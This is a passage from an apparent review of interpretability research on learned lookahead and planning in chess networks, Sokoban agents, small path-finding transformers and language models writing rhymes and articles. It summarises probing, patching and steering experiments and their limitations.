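The 92% figure applies to puzzles that T82 solves and that have one clear line. In a quiet position with several reasonable plans, there may be no single third ply to predict. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that T82 looks ahead in every position, and they designed their filter to find positions where it probably does.

The filter also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved there. All the effects were weaker when the two squares differed. In those puzzles, the special entry in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other entries combined, so part of this mechanism may be specific to sacrifices.

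The most serious limitation for the question of competence is that the researchers used a weaker network to choose both the puzzles and the alterations. This was a sensible way to find lookahead, but it builds a difference between a strong and a weak network into the data. They didn't examine the weaker network for lookahead, which it might use on the easier puzzles they filtered out. The experiment therefore shows that a strong network can look ahead, but not whether it does so more or less than a weaker one.

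Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play. They didn't test whether T82 compares several lines, which the narrow definition of search requires.

### Longer lines and rival moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied the same network on longer lines and on positions with two good moves. He sorted puzzles by which of their moves land on the same square. In the knight sacrifice, the first two plies land on g6 and the third elsewhere, so he labeled the pattern 112.

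In most of the five-ply patterns, patching the landing square of the fifth ply affected the choice of the first move. The effect ranged from strong in pattern 11223 to barely detectable in 11233. For the seventh ply, a probe's accuracy was low but still better than on a random network. Cruz concludes that T82 processes information up to seven plies ahead (four of the player's own moves and three replies), and that this is close to its limit.

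Head L12H12 has its greatest effect in lines that end in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, is more active in longer lines that don't. L12H12 also responds to the same arrangement of landing squares whether it occurs at the start of a line or two plies later, which suggests that T82 can reuse one method at different depths. But Cruz can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching, since a network could also learn to recognise that arrangement wherever it occurs.

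Opponents' replies are harder to detect. When a reply lands on a different square from the other moves, patching that square has no significant direct effect on the first move, although probes can recover some information about the reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that suppressing the opponent's best defence doesn't make the first move any worse. Patching alone might therefore lead a researcher to conclude that the network ignores the opponent's replies.

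The closest test of search used 609 puzzles in which T82 gave each of two first moves a probability of about half. For example, one line might be a knight sacrifice followed by a rook mate, and the other a queen check followed by a bishop mate. Cruz patched the square where the bishop would land and checked whether the knight sacrifice became more likely. In puzzles of this kind it often did, and patching the square where the rook would land often made the queen check more likely.

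The network may not need a special mechanism to compare the two lines. Its output stage turns scores into probabilities that add up to one, so lowering the score of one move raises the probability of the other. But if T82 scores several moves partly by what would follow from them, and the output stage favours the highest score, the whole process fits the narrow definition of search. Unlike a tree search, it would evaluate the candidates side by side in the same layers instead of one after another.

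Lin and colleagues found signs of this parallel processing in BT4. They broke its computation into thousands of simpler components, called features, many of which correspond to something a chess player would recognise, such as an opposing rook's control of a row. For each of BT4's two most probable moves, they identified the 100 features with the most influence on that move's probability. On average, the two sets shared 7.05% of their combined features. The overlap was 1.63% when BT4 strongly preferred one move and 8.39% when it had no clear preference. Removing a feature affected other features in its own set much more than those in the other set.

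BT4 evaluates competing candidate moves with largely separate parts of the network. That is compatible with search, but also with different heuristics for different parts of the board. The output stage also encourages this separation because it scores each move from its start and destination squares. In a case study of one position, Lin and colleagues found in BT4 the lookahead that Jenner's team had described and traced more of the steps behind it. This extends the finding to a stronger network, but one position can't show how often BT4 looks ahead.

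### Solutions that appear and then disappear

A network that looks ahead may still play a move other than the one its lookahead favors. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found thousands of puzzles in which this happens. They returned to T82, used a version of the logit lens to get a separate chess player from each layer, and had these players compete in a tournament.

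| Last layer used | Input only | 0 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 (full network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 351 | 609 | 993 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

Playing strength rises quickly up to layer 5, gains only 89 points over the next five layers, and then gains almost 1,200 over the last four. Patching shows that the third ply's square is already important at layers 10 and 11, where the network would still play like a weak amateur if it stopped. The middle layers can evidently hold useful information about a future move before the output stage can use it to choose a good move. Strength starts to climb steeply at layer 12, where L12H12 carries that information to the first move's square. The timing suggests that L12H12 contributes to the climb, though much else happens in that layer.

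Through the middle layers, the network's ranking of moves has almost no correlation with its final ranking. This differs from how Kees and janus read the results on language models, where the model settles on an early favourite and gradually becomes surer of it. In one mate in two, the winning knight sacrifice ranks first at layer 6 with 27%. A queen check that loses the queen leads at layer 9 with 49%, and a rook move leads at layer 12, before the knight sacrifice returns to first place and finishes with 88%. These changes could come from the network trying one candidate after another or from different heuristics taking effect at different layers, and the logit lens can't distinguish the two.

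Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if some middle layer solves it but the full network doesn't. To study these puzzles, they applied the same filters as Jenner and colleagues and selected cases where the full network got the first move wrong but gave more than 50% probability to each of the winning side's later moves once the earlier ones had been played. The second condition ensured that the network could carry out the rest of the solution. They found 8,648 such puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

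In forgotten puzzles, about 87% of the solutions involve a sacrifice and 77% of the correct moves give check, but the network plays a quiet move instead in 68% of cases. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two, which even a little reliable lookahead should be enough to find.

The obvious explanation would be that lookahead fails in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues checked by repeating the earlier experiments, and the results had the same pattern as on solved puzzles:

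- The landing square of the third ply again became unusually important in the middle and late layers.
- Removing the special entry in L12H12 still reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In one mate in two, it cut the move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.
- A probe identified the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

The patching and ablation effects were somewhat smaller than before, but the correct move also started with a lower probability, so its probability had less room to fall. In some of these puzzles, lookahead had also put the correct move on top in the second-to-last layer. Among puzzles where patching detected lookahead and that layer still ranked the correct move first, removing the single entry displaced the move in 29.9%.

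In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the network still ranks the correct move first after the last attention step and replaces it only in the calculation that follows, within the final layer.

### Steering the network away from safe moves

Because quiet moves so often replaced sacrifices, Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. They measured such preferences using the formulas by which an old version of Stockfish scores features of a position, such as the safety of a player's king. For any such feature c, a layer's preference is

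preference = Σ probability of move × (c after the move − c before it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sacrifice lowers king safety by 20 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives each move a 50% probability has a king-safety preference of −5, and one that gives the sacrifice 10% and the quiet move 90% has a preference of +7. On real positions, early and middle layers favoured attacking the opponent, while later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

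The researchers then tested whether this shift causes the forgetting. They used positions from ordinary games to find the direction in a layer's activations that most increased a given preference, then pushed the activations the opposite way. Reducing the emphasis on the opponent's threats at layer 13, just before the final layer, worked best. It raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4% on a general set of 10,000, and recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

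This is good evidence that the preference for safe moves contributes to the override. Pushing in random directions helped much less. But with the adjustment, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the adjustment can't only be releasing answers the network had already found. Puzzles reward checks and sacrifices, and a network that became more aggressive would solve more of them even if it had no suppressed solutions. The adjustment also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved.

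A preference for safety probably helps in ordinary games, where most sacrifices lose. Miłosz and colleagues warn against judging chess networks by puzzles alone. Further training on puzzles raised BT4's accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its playing strength by about 258 Elo points. Training by self-play, with a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network rated highly, raised accuracy by about one percentage point without that loss.

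Leela's policy learns to imitate a tree search, but this probably doesn't explain its preference for the quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the training target would have favoured the solution. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's own value output also rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the policy's move. Comparing the two ratings would therefore have avoided nearly all of these mistakes, which may help to explain why one ply of external search still improves BT4.

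Finding lookahead in a network is therefore not enough to predict its move. A researcher could find a representation of the mating move and show that it raises the probability of the sacrifice, but the network might still play something else. Conversely, someone who saw only that the network missed a mate in two might wrongly conclude that it can't look three plies ahead. In Logan's theory, a calculation can finish too late to affect the response, whereas in the forgotten puzzles it does influence the output, but a competing preference outweighs it.

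### Does lookahead grow with playing strength?

Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in six Leela networks of different sizes, but examined lookahead in only one, T82. Cruz also studied T82, as did Jenner and colleagues, while Lin and colleagues studied BT4 with different methods. BT4 is stronger than T82, but because the methods differed, these experiments can't establish which network looks ahead more. They also don't follow a network through training to see whether lookahead appears early, late or only for a while.

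The evidence on harder positions is also indirect. Sandmann and colleagues report that the share of difficult puzzles solved rises fastest in the last layers, up to 24.8 times as fast per layer as in the middle of the network. Solving difficult puzzles therefore depends especially on late processing. This processing includes the step that carries information back from the third ply, but it also includes much else, and the comparison doesn't measure lookahead. Cruz's results vary with the geometry of the line and with whether it ends in mate, neither of which is the same as difficulty.

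A direct test would measure lookahead on the same positions in saved copies of one network from different stages of training, and in networks of several sizes but the same design. The researchers would have to choose the positions without using any of the networks as a filter, and include both easy and hard ones, with some unlike anything in the training games. They could use the same measurements as Jenner and colleagues: how much the first move depends on the squares of later moves, and how well a probe can identify those moves.

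If training replaces lookahead with stored answers, a network should eventually depend less on later squares in easy positions that it still solves. The idea that competence removes search would have much stronger support if this dependence also shrank in positions near the limit of each network's ability while the networks were still getting better at them.

Such a test would have to match networks on how probable the correct move was to begin with, because patching effects depend on that probability, as the forgotten puzzles show. It would also have to allow for the possibility that capable networks store the same information in several places. Lin and colleagues studied a position where White's queen can give mate on h7 with a bishop's support, and found features in three different layers that carried information about the bishop to h7. Cutting the bishop's square off from all three lowered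 the probability of the mating move only from 28.8% to 23.4%, while subtracting twice the features' contribution lowered it to 0.7%. If stronger networks contain more of this duplication, removing one component at a time would make their lookahead seem weaker even if they did just as much of it.

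## Planning inside networks trained on Sokoban and mazes

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. It is better suited than chess to studying how competence relates to visible search, because a very small network can play it well and researchers can give some of these networks extra time before a move.

In Sokoban, the player can push a box but not pull it, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. A less obvious mistake is to push the nearest box onto its target first and block the only route for another. The player may not notice until many moves later, when nothing can undo it. In the standard collection of levels, which have four boxes each, a typical solution takes about 30 moves. A random generator produces the levels, so a network can't get far by memorising solutions. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means that a fast general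 method for it would give a fast method for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

### A network that benefits from waiting

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on Sokoban by trial and error, with rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels. They gave it no planning algorithm and no model of the game for trying out moves. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them using the numbers for nearby squares. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move and carries the numbers over to the next move, so it can continue an unfinished calculation.

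After a billion steps of training, Guez and colleagues' network solved 99% of new levels. Three networks whose designs imitated planning procedures solved between 56% and 84%. Making the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved by about five percentage points. A simpler recurrent network, without the grid layout, gained nothing from waiting.

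Search would make the network do better with extra time, but doing better doesn't prove that it searches. A commenter on *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about a copy of this network, asked whether the extra steps might only let it compute more complex features of the current position. An ordinary network with more layers could do the same without considering any future moves. Researchers had to look at the network's activations to answer the question.

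### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of the same design and guessed what it would need to represent to plan. For each square, they trained one probe to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The probes were given only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for that square, but they did far better than probes given the board itself.

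When these predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they mostly form routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the network first lays out a direct route that is impossible, then replaces it with a longer one. In another, it switches a box to a different target. Bush and colleagues chose these examples by eye, but they also ran a test on 1,000 levels in which they made the network wait for five steps. The arrows predicted its later moves more accurately as it waited.

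To test whether the network uses these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They changed its activations so that it represented the squares on the short route as ones the player would never enter and the first square of the long route as part of the plan. The player then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed. Random changes of similar size succeeded about 30% of the time. The same intervention on a box's route succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, against 4% to 32% for random changes. The levels were simple and came from only 25 designs of each kind, rotated and reflected. But the experiment shows that the network's moves depend on its representation of later moves, which is hard to explain if the extra steps only improve its representation of the current position.

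### How routes grow, compete and disappear

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the weights that produce such plans. Their network has 1.29 million parameters and 96 channels. Each layer computes 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers across all the squares. The researchers inspected every channel and found 59 that hold parts of a plan. For example, a high value in a "box down" channel means that a box on that square will later move down. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times. When the researchers erased what the 59 channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%.

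Suppose a box has to move several squares down and several to the right across open floor. The network first marks a few squares leading away from the box and a few leading towards the target. Learned weights then copy each mark to the next square in the same direction. The weights that start turns are weaker, so a route tends to run straight until something blocks it. Targets and obstacles contribute negative values that stop the route from extending further.

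The box now has two possible routes, down then right or right then down. On the box's square, the channels for the two directions suppress each other, and the slightly stronger one soon shuts off the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

The network can also abandon a route it has started. In one large level, a route growing backward from the target passes a junction and runs into a wall. The wall produces a strong negative value, which spreads back along the route through the same weights that built it. This weakens the original choice at the junction, and the network switches to the other branch. When the researchers forced the negative value to be positive, the network drew its route straight through the wall.

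| Part of a textbook search | Closest match in the Sokoban network |
|---|---|
| A representation of each possible state | No single one, since it handles each box separately |
| A model of where each action leads | Weights that extend a route by one square and stop it at obstacles |
| A rule for what to explore next | A preference for straight lines and, at short range, for heading towards boxes and targets |
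| A way to choose between plans | The strength of the activations along each route |

This is search in the narrow sense, because the network generates alternative routes and selects the stronger one. But it compares parts of a solution, and Taufeeque and colleagues found no list of complete solutions with a score for each. The comparison is also crude, since the network favours whichever route connects first. In ordinary play this is usually the shortest, because all routes grow at about the same speed. In one test, they started the network with two partial routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one, which had the stronger activations. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one.

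Training penalised every step, so a preference for early connection differs slightly from the objective that training rewarded. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer with a learned value function, although in a talk they called it only "sort of a value function". The wording in the talk seems about right. Hubinger and colleagues required a mesa-optimizer to have an objective represented inside it, whereas here the same numbers both describe a route and rank it. There is therefore no obvious single place to change the network's goal.

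### Extra thinking as the network improves

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) trained the network that Taufeeque and colleagues later analyzed, and described it in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. At the end of training, it solved 76.6% of medium levels when it moved immediately and 81.3% when it first waited for six steps. Waiting let it solve an additional 6.9% of all medium levels, but it also failed 2.2% that it had solved without waiting.

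The gain came largely from avoiding hasty pushes. In one level, the network without extra time pushes the wrong box first, and another box can then never reach its target. After waiting, it starts with a different box and solves the level. Levels with longer solutions tended to need more waiting, but waiting time was only weakly related to the number of positions a standard search program had to examine. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suspect the program and the network use different heuristics. The result would also make sense if the network spent most of its extra time extending routes and little comparing many alternatives.

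They also measured this benefit in copies of the network saved throughout training, subtracting each copy's success rate with no extra steps from its rate with eight. Their two test sets came from Guez and colleagues. The medium set contains levels that a smaller network with no memory between moves had failed ten times. The hard set contains levels that a full-sized network had failed ten times, so it is a reasonable sample of problems near the limit of this design.

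The benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training and grew a little more until about 200 million. After that, it stayed about the same on the hard levels and slowly shrank on the medium ones until training ended at 2 billion steps. Over roughly the same period, the share of medium levels the network solved without waiting rose from 47.9% (at 100 million steps) to 76.6%. At the end, it still solved only 42.8% of the hard levels.

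Extra computation became less helpful on the problems the network was mastering but kept helping on those it mostly failed. Amortization predicts this pattern, which resembles what happened when Campitelli and Gobet gave strong chess players harder positions.

However, the decline on medium levels may be partly a ceiling effect, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the network searched less. At 100 million steps, the network was failing over half of the medium levels, so extra time could help it solve many more than at the end, when it was failing less than a quarter. The 4.7-point gain at the end still amounts to a fifth of the remaining failures.

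The network may also have learned to delay acting so that it can compute for longer. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles start within the first five moves, and making the network wait for six steps removes about three-quarters of the early ones. When Garriga-Alonso and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the network then made the same moves as it had after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. On hard levels, its plans were worse than usual when a circle began and improved faster than usual during it.

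Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that, as training went on, better heuristics left fewer medium-difficulty levels needing extra computation, and the network also got better at pacing when extra computation would help. The first change would reduce search, while the second would only move it from the waiting steps added by the experimenter into the network's own play. Counting how often the network paces in circles at each saved checkpoint would help to separate the two.

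The weights also suggest that the network kept its ability to search. Bush and colleagues found that the benefit of waiting rose together with the accuracy of their probes during the first 50 million steps of their own network's training. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the weights that make rival directions suppress each other had taken their characteristic form by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. These weights kept strengthening until the end, even during the long period when the benefit of waiting on medium levels was shrinking. Strong weights don't show how often the network has to choose between routes, but they are good evidence that it kept the mechanism for doing so.

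### Finding a path in a single pass

Letting a network wait before it moves can't reveal planning if the network has no memory. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also trained a feedforward network, which computes each move from scratch, with more than twice as many parameters as the recurrent one. It solved 97.9% of standard levels, compared with 99.3% for the recurrent network. A probe could still read its future box movements about as accurately as the recurrent network's. The plan formed over its early and middle layers instead of over time.

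*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest account of how a transformer finds a path in one pass. The model, which has six layers and 1.2 million parameters, is given a tree's connections in shuffled order and a goal, and must output the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it found the correct path in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

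Suppose the root A leads to B and C, C leads to D and E, and E leads to the goal, F. Searching forward from A means choosing between B and C, and possibly exploring both. Working backwards from F requires no choices, because each node has only one parent. F comes from E, E from C, and C from A, so the first step is C. The transformer learned to work backwards like this, moving up the tree as information passes through its layers.

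Six layers are too few to work all the way back from a goal more than five connections away, so the model also works backwards from other nodes at the same time, producing several pieces of path that later layers can use. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as working out sub-paths that may prove relevant later, instead of doing one sequential search. Some of the pieces may be useless, but the model doesn't need to score them against each other because only one chain leads up from the goal.

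By the narrow definition, this transformer solves a planning problem with little or no search, as Xu and colleagues' small transformer seems to have done on star-shaped graphs. A researcher who looked for a comparison between B and C would find none and might wrongly conclude that the model had memorised its answers.

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same task in a single-layer model that writes out its steps as text. The model first writes the path from goal to root, then reverses it.

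### From small networks to large ones

The Sokoban results show that ordinary training can produce a planner that nobody designed. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the result didn't depend on a single training run. But researchers chose Sokoban because simple pattern recognition isn't enough to play it well. In this it resembles the random mazes for which even Vendrov thought training might produce search. A planner in Sokoban is therefore weak evidence about tasks with many patterns to learn, where networks might search less or only when the patterns fail.

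The network's layers have the same layout as the board and apply the same weights to every square, so it can build a route by copying marks from one square to the next. Recurrent networks without a grid did much worse in Guez and colleagues' experiments. The grid also makes the plan unusually easy to read, and most language models don't have one. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that transformers and other designs might learn a different algorithm even for Sokoban.

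The learned search is also less general than a textbook search algorithm. Guez and colleagues' network could handle seven boxes after training on four, with little loss in performance. But Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that theirs failed on long zigzag corridors once the board reached 16 by 16 squares, however long it was given to compute. Taufeeque and colleagues traced such failures to activations that fade as a route gets longer. When they multiplied the weights that maintain the network's memory by 1.2, it solved zigzags on boards of up to 25 by 25 squares, which is good evidence that they had understood the mechanism. The original failure shows that the network had learned to search only about as far as its training levels required.

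Even in this favourable case, the explanation is incomplete. Twenty-one of the 96 channels have no clear label, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't say how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving an obstacle or the player slightly can change the network's plan for no apparent reason. A large language model has far more components, and researchers can't start by guessing that it stores a direction for each square, as they could with Sokoban. They first have to work out what the steps of its plans would be.

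## Planning inside language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each one in a forward pass. This procedure doesn't require the model to choose later words in advance, but some texts are hard to write without doing so. For example, a poet who ignores the rhyme until the last word of a line may find that no rhyming word fits. The obvious sign of planning is therefore that the model represents a word internally well before writing it.

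### Why a readable future isn't a plan

Researchers have often trained probes to predict later words or topics from a model's activations, and some have treated a probe's success as evidence of planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, because the current one determines them all. But the model only has to add two each time, so the probe may be computing numbers that the model hasn't computed yet.

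Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap in a more natural task. Models continued a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal, and they used probes to predict the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt. With four animals to choose from, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 out of 1 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model. They then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases. The words before the animal weren't specific to it either. In "a small, curious fox", for example, the adjectives would fit a cat equally well.

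The text of a story can also reveal what will happen later in it. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four open models write 2,000 stories, which another model divided into 23,355 events. Probes predicted the type of an upcoming event, such as a change in a relationship, better than guesses based on how often each type occurred, and they did so for at least four events ahead. However, their clear advantage over predictors that saw only the text so far was limited to the next event. For later events, much of what the probes found may have been available to anyone reading the story. Successful prediction also didn't guarantee control over what a model wrote. Pushing activations in the direction that a probe associated with social events changed how many of them the model OLMo wrote, but the same method didn't give comparable control over Gemma, whose future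 events were the easiest to predict.

Hanna and Ameisen define planning causally, with two conditions. The first is forward planning, in which a representation of a word causes the model to produce that word sometime after the next token. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that suit it. Suppose a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". If it already represents Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation stops it from producing "Austin", it has planned forward. But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so it probably hasn't planned backward.

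A model can meet both conditions without comparing any alternatives. By the narrow definition, then, it can plan without searching.

### The rabbit couplet

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) provided the first causal evidence of such planning in a language model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To study how the model produced this line, they trained a transcoder, an auxiliary network that reproduces part of a model's calculation using features that are mostly inactive and ideally stand for one concept each.

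Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. Suppressing them also removed the comparison in the original line, because the rabbit features had promoted features for making comparisons, which led to the words "like a".

The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", where the mention of a path prepares for the rabbit. But an injection shows only that the model can use a plan someone else supplies. The suppression experiment is better evidence about ordinary writing, because it removed a plan the model had formed itself.

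This case comes closer to search than most, since the model identifies several possible rhymes before it begins the line. Suppressing one leads the model to use another, much as patching one sequence of moves in a chess network can make the network favour an alternative. But the experiment doesn't show how the model ranks the rhymes. It may choose "rabbit" simply because the first line mentions a carrot, without working out which word would make the better line. The evidence also comes from a small number of examples in a closed model, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment.

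### Planning for an accountant

Hanna and Ameisen studied how planning changes with size in five open Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. A typical prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. The prompts covered 458 nouns, 105 of which needed "an".

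Every model chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct. The two smallest models also chose "a" whenever "an" was correct. The 4B and 8B models did progressively better on the "an" cases, but only the 14B model got more than 80% of them right.

The smaller models might simply not have known the nouns, so Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether they could produce the later word when given the right one before it. Even the smallest managed this for a majority of the nouns. A second task made the point more clearly. The prompt "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is 1". Small models could do the subtraction but still produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog". They were able to work out the later word, but it didn't affect their choice of the earlier one. (On this task, the 8B model was already perfect.)

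Hanna and Ameisen then used transcoders to draw feature circuits, graphs of how features raise one another's activity from input to output. In the 14B model, the description of the job activates features for "accountant". The "accountant" features activate article-promoting features, which raise the probability of "an".

Two experiments tested this account. The first set a model's planning features to zero on prompts it had answered correctly. The probability of the right article fell, but almost only where that article was "an". The second multiplied a model's planning features by five on prompts it had got wrong. The probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help.

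When the mid-sized models wrongly chose "a", they had far fewer active planning features than when they correctly chose "an", so they have much of the mechanism but don't always activate it. The smallest models seldom had any active planning features, and the 14B model had many even when it made a mistake.

Much of the effect of the "accountant" features on the probability of "an" passes through intermediate features. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, so that only direct effects remained, the effects were much weaker. The features therefore don't raise the probability of "an" merely because the model represents the two words in similar ways. The model may also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but that explanation fits "is 1" less well, because the model has to calculate the number.

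Removing the planning features has almost no effect on "a". "A" is much more common than "an", so a model can usually get it right by default. The planning features matter when the default would be wrong. A researcher who tested only professions that take "a" could therefore see almost no change and wrongly conclude that the model can't plan.

The ability also varies between tasks. In Spanish, where the models had to choose between the articles "el" and "la", none got more than about 60% of the "la" cases right. They had few planning features for these nouns, and changing those features had little effect. In Chinese, a noun determines which measure word comes before it, much as English speakers say a "loaf" of bread. Replacing the planning features in one sentence with those from another produced the expected measure word between about 20% and 52% of the time, with larger models generally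 scoring higher. That test used only ten sentences. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models learn separate planning mechanisms for common tasks rather than one planner for all of them.

### Do open models plan their couplets?

An article is usually only one word away from its noun, so to test planning over a longer distance, Hanna and Ameisen also gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of couplets to complete. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, but its circuits generally looked different from Claude's. They showed little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line break directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it picked up the sound to rhyme with.

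Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for another sound. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the steered line and the original line, then had the model fill in the missing word while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model was equally likely to produce that rhyme after either line, so the changed wording of the steered line had not helped lead to it.

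A few circuits contained features for a particular word, such as "night", which helped produce the phrase "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features in ordinary stories, the 14B model sometimes adapted the preceding words to fit, but it produced both the word and a coherent sentence adapted to it only about 10% of the time. Planning several tokens ahead was rare even in the largest model they could examine this way.

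Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models. For each pair of rhymes, they calculated a steering vector:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activations for the new rhyme − average activations for the old rhyme)

They added this vector at a single token near the end of the first line. In one example, Gemma2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

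Maar and colleagues tested whether models wrote the middle of a line to fit its planned ending. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. Without the first line, nothing in the text showed that the word should rhyme. All the models still produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and lines written while a model was steered toward a new rhyme generally led to that rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original. They found this backward planning even in models with 1 billion parameters, though it was stronger in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

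The two tests probably disagree because one can detect smaller effects than the other. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, so the model had a strong cue to the rhyming word regardless of the words before it. A small contribution from those words could easily have gone unnoticed. Maar and colleagues removed the cue, which makes a small contribution easier to detect but also allows other explanations. Lines that end in "night" or "light" may share a subject as well as a sound, so the steering vector might push the model towards writing about darkness and moonlight. "Night" would then be a likely ending even if the model hadn't planned it.

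### Readable plans and plans in use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) applied probes and activation patching to the same couplets in three families of open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They asked whether the line break holds information about the coming rhyme, as it did in Claude, and whether the model uses that information.

Probes detected more information about the upcoming rhyme in larger models. Ma and Rui compared how well a probe could predict the rhyming word from the line break and from the first token after it. In Gemma-3, the largest gap in accuracy rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the gap was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest model of each family. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead, about the distance to the rhyme, did no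 better than guessing from token frequency.

The patching test used pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "filled with silent doom" and "filled with silent dread". The researchers ran a model on both lines, copied the activations at one token from the second run into the first, and checked whether the couplet now rhymed with "dread". In one successful case, the couplet ended with "a creaking bed". The table gives the share of couplets that switched rhyme when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer.

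| Model | Patching the last word of the first line | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B made much use of the rhyme information at the line break. Around layer 30 of its 62 layers, patching the last word stopped working and patching the line break began to work. Five attention heads accounted for about 90% of this transfer. The other models kept using the rhyme information at the last word, although a probe could also find it at the line break in the largest of them.

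Size alone can't explain the difference, since Llama-3 70B is far larger than Gemma-3 27B and shows almost no effect. Maar and colleagues could also steer the much smaller Gemma2 9B at the line break. The families must differ in some other way that affects where a model stores its plan.

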